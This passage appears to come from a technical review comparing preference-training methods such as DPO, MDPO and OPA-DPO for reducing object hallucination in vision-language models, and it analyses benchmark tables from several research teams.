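DPO may also have made the smaller model name fewer objects. With DPO, that model's response-level hallucination rate was 35% lower than with MDPO, but its object-level rate was only 13% lower. If false mentions are scattered fairly evenly across descriptions, the model named at least a quarter fewer objects per description with DPO, which would account for about two thirds of the response-level gap. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the two rates were 26% and 21% lower, so naming fewer objects explains much less of the gap.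 Liu and colleagues do not report coverage or response length, which would show whether DPO made the models name fewer objects.

The yes/no results also suggest that DPO made the model reluctant to say that something is present. AMBER calculates F1 with "no" as the positive class. For the smaller model, DPO raised F1 by 8 points without raising accuracy, so the model almost certainly gained correct "no" answers and lost correct "yes" answers. If every answer was a clear yes or no, correct "yes" answers made up 31% of all answers before training, 3% after DPO and 20% after MDPO.

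These shares are rough. The same calculation gives an impossible negative share for the 13-billion-parameter DPO model, probably because some of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no". Still, a good part of MDPO's lead in accuracy seems to come from avoiding a bias that DPO introduced. Avoiding it may have required little improvement in vision. The bias may also have helped DPO on Object HalBench by making its descriptions more cautious.

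### Training pairs that differ in one detail

While testing S-VCO, Wu and colleagues ran DPO and MDPO on both the sample of Silkie pairs from the MDPO experiments and MVC, where the two responses differ in a single visual detail. The last column gives the average relative gain over nine scores.

| Model | Data | Training | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
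| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Silkie | DPO | 2.06 | 65% | 0.82% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Silkie | MDPO | 2.39 | 57% | 2.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | MVC | DPO | 2.45 | 53% | 7.54% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | MVC | MDPO | 2.29 | 56% | 1.43% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, 7B | Silkie | DPO | 2.70 | 48% | −0.11% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, 7B | Silkie | MDPO | 2.97 | 42% | 1.88% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, 7B | MVC | DPO | 2.92 | 38% | 4.70% |
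| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, 7B | MVC | MDPO | 3.04 | 38% | 4.67% |

With the Silkie data, MDPO beat DPO on both models. With MVC, it tied with DPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and lost on the other model. The loss is weak evidence against MDPO, because Wu and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to a tenth of DPO's to keep training stable, and most of that model's scores then barely changed. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gives the fairer comparison, and on that model MDPO had no advantage over DPO when the response pairs already focused on a visual detail.

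Training LLaVA-1.5 with MDPO on Silkie also weakened two abilities that depend on the image, although MDPO is meant to increase the image's influence. Accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, was 46.4% before training, 49.2% after DPO and 41.7% after MDPO. Accuracy on MMVP, a test of fine visual distinctions, was 56.0% before training, 54.3% after DPO and 50.3% after MDPO. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave showed no comparable loss.

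### Gains on existence and losses on relations

In their work on IC-VCO, Deng and colleagues compared DPO and MDPO on two models, using two kinds of second image with each. The table shows MDPO's score minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Model and second images | AMBER existence | AMBER relations | CRPE existence | CRPE relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | +2.25 | −1.55 | +2.24 | −0.54 |
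| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | +0.08 | −1.56 | +2.92 | +2.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | +3.31 | −8.05 | +0.11 | −0.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | +2.04 | −4.60 | +0.67 | +0.40 |

On AMBER, MDPO did better on existence and worse on relations in all four settings, though the smallest gain was only about four questions. A tendency to answer "no" could produce this pattern. It wouldn't help on CRPE's multiple-choice questions, where MDPO still led on existence but had mixed results on relations. The gain on existence is therefore probably real, at least for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, while the loss on relations may be due more to AMBER's format.

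The anchor could explain much of this pattern. Deng and colleagues removed the anchors from IC-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images, so the anchors' effect can be compared with MDPO's lead over DPO on the same model and data. R-Bench, which appears in two of the rows, tests models on distorted photographs and the clean originals.

| Measure | MDPO minus DPO | IC-VCO with anchors minus without |
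|---|---|---|
| AMBER attributes | +2.15 | +4.43 |
| AMBER existence | +0.08 | +1.83 |
| AMBER relations | −1.56 | −3.09 |
| CRPE existence | +2.92 | +4.32 |
| CRPE relations | +2.05 | +2.84 |
| R-Bench, distorted images | +2.42 | +3.13 |
| R-Bench, clean images | +4.45 | +3.33 |
| BLINK | +1.00 | +2.83 |

The signs agree in all eight rows, including the negative one. They disagree on two of the three HallusionBench scores, but by less than a point each way. If the anchor alone can raise and lower the same scores, MDPO's lead in this experiment need not come from comparing images.

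This argument assumes that the DPO baseline had no anchor. Deng and colleagues state that they used the same anchor weight for all methods, which leaves it unclear whether DPO had one. It probably didn't, because its scores are close to those of IC-VCO without anchors on attributes (78.16% and 77.81%) and CRPE existence (89.35% and 89.83%), and identical on both parts of R-Bench. Training with DPO and an anchor but no image contrast would test this directly. Wang and colleagues ran that combination on Bunny, where the image contrast helped more than the anchor did.

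### Responses that the model might write itself

Other models wrote most of the responses in the Silkie data. Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, argue that DPO learns very little from such off-policy data. The objective behind DPO penalises distance from the reference model, and a response that the reference model would almost never write is very far from it.

They even say that DPO can never learn such a response. That is true only if its starting probability is zero, which doesn't happen in a language model. But learning it is still difficult in practice, because DPO measures progress relative to the starting probability. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a corrected description from −100 to −60 and leaves the rejected one unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is already 4 and the weight on further training has fallen to 0.018, yet the model is still extremely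 unlikely to write the description.

OPA-DPO (On-Policy Alignment DPO) therefore brings the responses closer to the model before comparing them:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V marks errors sentence by sentence and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on existing good answers makes both more likely.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for preference training, which uses manipulated images with 30% of their pixels masked.

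For 200 heavily corrected responses, DPO without step 3 barely changed the average log-probability per token, while the full procedure raised it clearly. The benchmark results also show a large effect:

| Model and training | AMBER responses with a false object | AMBER Cover | Response-level rate, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
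| 7B, preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B, both, without image contrast | 15.4% | 50.7% | 14.7% |
| 7B, both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| 13B, none | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 13B, fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| 13B, preference training only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| 13B, both, without image contrast | 16.9% | 53.1% | 21.3% |
| 13B, both | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

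Adding the fine-tuning step to preference training lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 10.0 and 16.4 points, compared with 1.7 and 5.0 for the image contrast. Some of the drop from fine-tuning may come from learning the corrected answers, since fine-tuning alone nearly halved the smaller model's rate. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of making the data on-policy.

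The image contrast also reduced coverage here, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. For the larger model, shorter responses could explain the whole fall in false mentions if about one in ten of the dropped mentions had been false. That is much more plausible than the 30% or more needed to explain the MDPO results in the same way.

The image contrast also unexpectedly stopped the model from repeating itself. Without it, about 16% of the smaller model's AMBER responses and 17% of the larger model's repeated a phrase or sentence endlessly, compared with less than 1% for the full method. The reason isn't clear. Repetition may also have distorted some hallucination scores, because a false object counts again each time the model repeats it. For the smaller model, adding the image contrast cut the object-level rate on Object HalBench from 9.9% to 4.3%, while the response-level rate hardly changed.

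On POPE's adversarial questions, OPA-DPO raised the smaller model's precision from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that the model answered "yes" for 68% of the objects that were present, down from 80%, and for 3% of those that were absent, down from 10%. Fine-tuning on the corrected answers alone had already produced almost the same scores, so the shift towards "no" came from those answers and not from the image contrast.

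The next table collects Object HalBench results from five teams. Kim and Yoon's VTC-5k and the sentence pairs from SENTINEL come from the experiments that gave the second image its own response. The methods in the first six rows add an anchor along with the image contrast.

| Model | Response pairs | Before training | Responses only | With image contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | Silkie | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% | −17.3 |
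| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Silkie | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% | −13.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Rewritten claims | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | +7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Rewritten claims | 51.2% | 15.4% | 20.9% | +5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | OPA-DPO corrections | 55.7% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | OPA-DPO corrections | 51.0% | 21.3% | 16.3% | −5.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | VTC-5k | 55.7% | 28.3% | 26.0% | −2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | VTC-5k | 51.0% | 36.0% | 30.3% | −5.7 |
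| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | SENTINEL | 52.7% | 5.5% | 1.5% | −4.0 |

The two large reductions came where response comparisons had achieved almost nothing. In the other cases, the change ranges from a small improvement to a clear setback. One reason may be that fewer errors remained to fix, but this can't be the only one, because SENTINEL started from the lowest rate and its remaining errors still fell by almost three quarters, with some loss of general accuracy.

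The off-policy argument doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The image-contrast loss uses the same correct responses as DPO, so responses too unlikely for the model to learn should limit both methods. Yet MDPO worked well on Silkie. Perhaps the image comparison is less affected because its two sides don't differ in writing style.

### Finer text comparisons and degraded images

Some methods combine the image contrast with more detailed comparisons of the text. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, compare responses at three levels: the whole response, segments of it and single tokens. They add an image contrast against noisy copies. For LLaVA-1.6, they report these hallucination rates:

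| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 42.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 43.8% | 38.9% |
| CHiP | 4.9% | 39.6% | 24.5% |

CHiP's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was less than half of DPO's, although the difference is only about 18 descriptions because LLaVA-1.6 already made few such errors. The AMBER result is stronger, with about 145 fewer faulty descriptions. Since CHiP changes both the text comparison and the image comparison, its lead over DPO doesn't show how much each change contributes. Wu and colleagues explain that MFPO (Modality-Fair Preference Optimization) also contrasts the original image with a noisy one.

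In Deng and colleagues' R-Bench results, the image contrast in MDPO did not obviously make models less accurate on distorted images than DPO did. MDPO scored 1.4 and 2.4 points higher than DPO for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, and between 0.2 points lower and 0.5 points higher for LLaVA-OneVision.

However, the drop from clean to distorted images was larger with MDPO than with DPO in three of the four settings. With synthetic second images, for example, LLaVA-OneVision dropped 7.2 points with MDPO and 5.8 with DPO. These models were trained on synthetic and edited pictures, so the results don't cover noise or crops, the manipulations most likely to cause the problem.

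Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, try to make models more robust to poor images. They use altered images to produce the responses and then compare the responses. The method builds two pairs for each image and prompt:

- For the first pair, it finds the region to which the model pays most attention. The model writes the preferred response with an enlarged view of that region added to the image, and the rejected response with the region partly erased.
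- For the second pair, the model writes the rejected response from a noisy image. It writes the preferred response from the original image, using the same subtraction of logits as visual contrastive decoding (VCD).

All the responses come from the model itself, so the data are on-policy and need no human labels. A filter removes pairs with awkward text and pairs whose log-probabilities differ by too much or too little, but it does not check whether the preferred response is correct. The second pair is more doubtful, since Bendre and colleagues found that VCD left more false objects in descriptions than greedy decoding did.

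Zhang and colleagues justify P²-DPO by arguing that the two responses in an ordinary pair depend on the image to a similar degree, so their gradients for the parts of the model that process vision largely cancel. Responses from a clear image and a damaged one differ more in how much they depend on the image and should produce a larger gradient. A larger gradient isn't necessarily more useful, however, and they describe part of the argument as heuristic. They report that P²-DPO beats methods trained on human feedback and handles degraded images better.

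### Methods that compare only responses

If the quality of the response pairs matters so much, an image contrast may be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tested the public versions of several 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 models alongside their own:

| Method | Image comparison | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | Object-level rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
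| TPO | No | 5.0% | 4.7% | 42.7% | 82.2% |
| RLAIF-V | No | 9.9% | 4.9% | 39.6% | 72.7% |
| OPA-DPO | Yes | 6.1% | 3.7% | 46.9% | 81.3% |
| MDPO, retrained | Yes | 19.9% | 10.1% | 50.0% | 80.6% |

RLAIF-V samples several answers from the model, has another open model judge them, and trains on the better and worse ones. TPO divides answers into topics and corrects errors topic by topic, keeping the two responses similar in style. TPO is a useful comparison because Liu and colleagues took their 21,400 images and prompts from it. TPO, which does not compare images, left a quarter as many faulty descriptions as MDPO, which was trained on the same images and prompts but different responses.

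TPO's low hallucination rate may be partly due to very sparse descriptions. Its response-level and object-level rates are almost equal, which would mean that its descriptions mention only about one COCO object each, unless the false mentions are concentrated in a few responses. The same estimate gives about two objects per description for the MDPO model and about three for the untrained model.

Yang and colleagues found that RLAIF-V lowered the share of AMBER responses with a false object from 34.7% to 16.2%, while coverage fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%. For MDPO, the published figures are 24.5% of responses with a false object and 52.4% coverage. RLAIF-V used more training pairs and a different source of feedback, so this isn't a controlled comparison of losses. The RLAIF-V results do show that response comparisons alone can more than halve object hallucination with little loss of coverage.

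Comparisons across papers are unreliable even when they test the same model. On Object HalBench, the public OPA-DPO model had a response-level hallucination rate of 13.0% in its developers' tests and 6.1% in those of Liu and colleagues. For RLAIF-V, the same two teams measured 16.0% and 9.9%. These differences are about as large as the gap between DPO and MDPO in the retraining experiment.

None of these comparisons shows what the image-contrast loss adds to a recent model such as Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL. The strongest model in the direct comparisons of DPO and MDPO covered here is LLaVA-OneVision, which Deng and colleagues used. With synthetic images, MDPO's average lead over DPO on five benchmarks was 0.73 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.32 for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. With edited images, the leads were 0.16 and 1.62.
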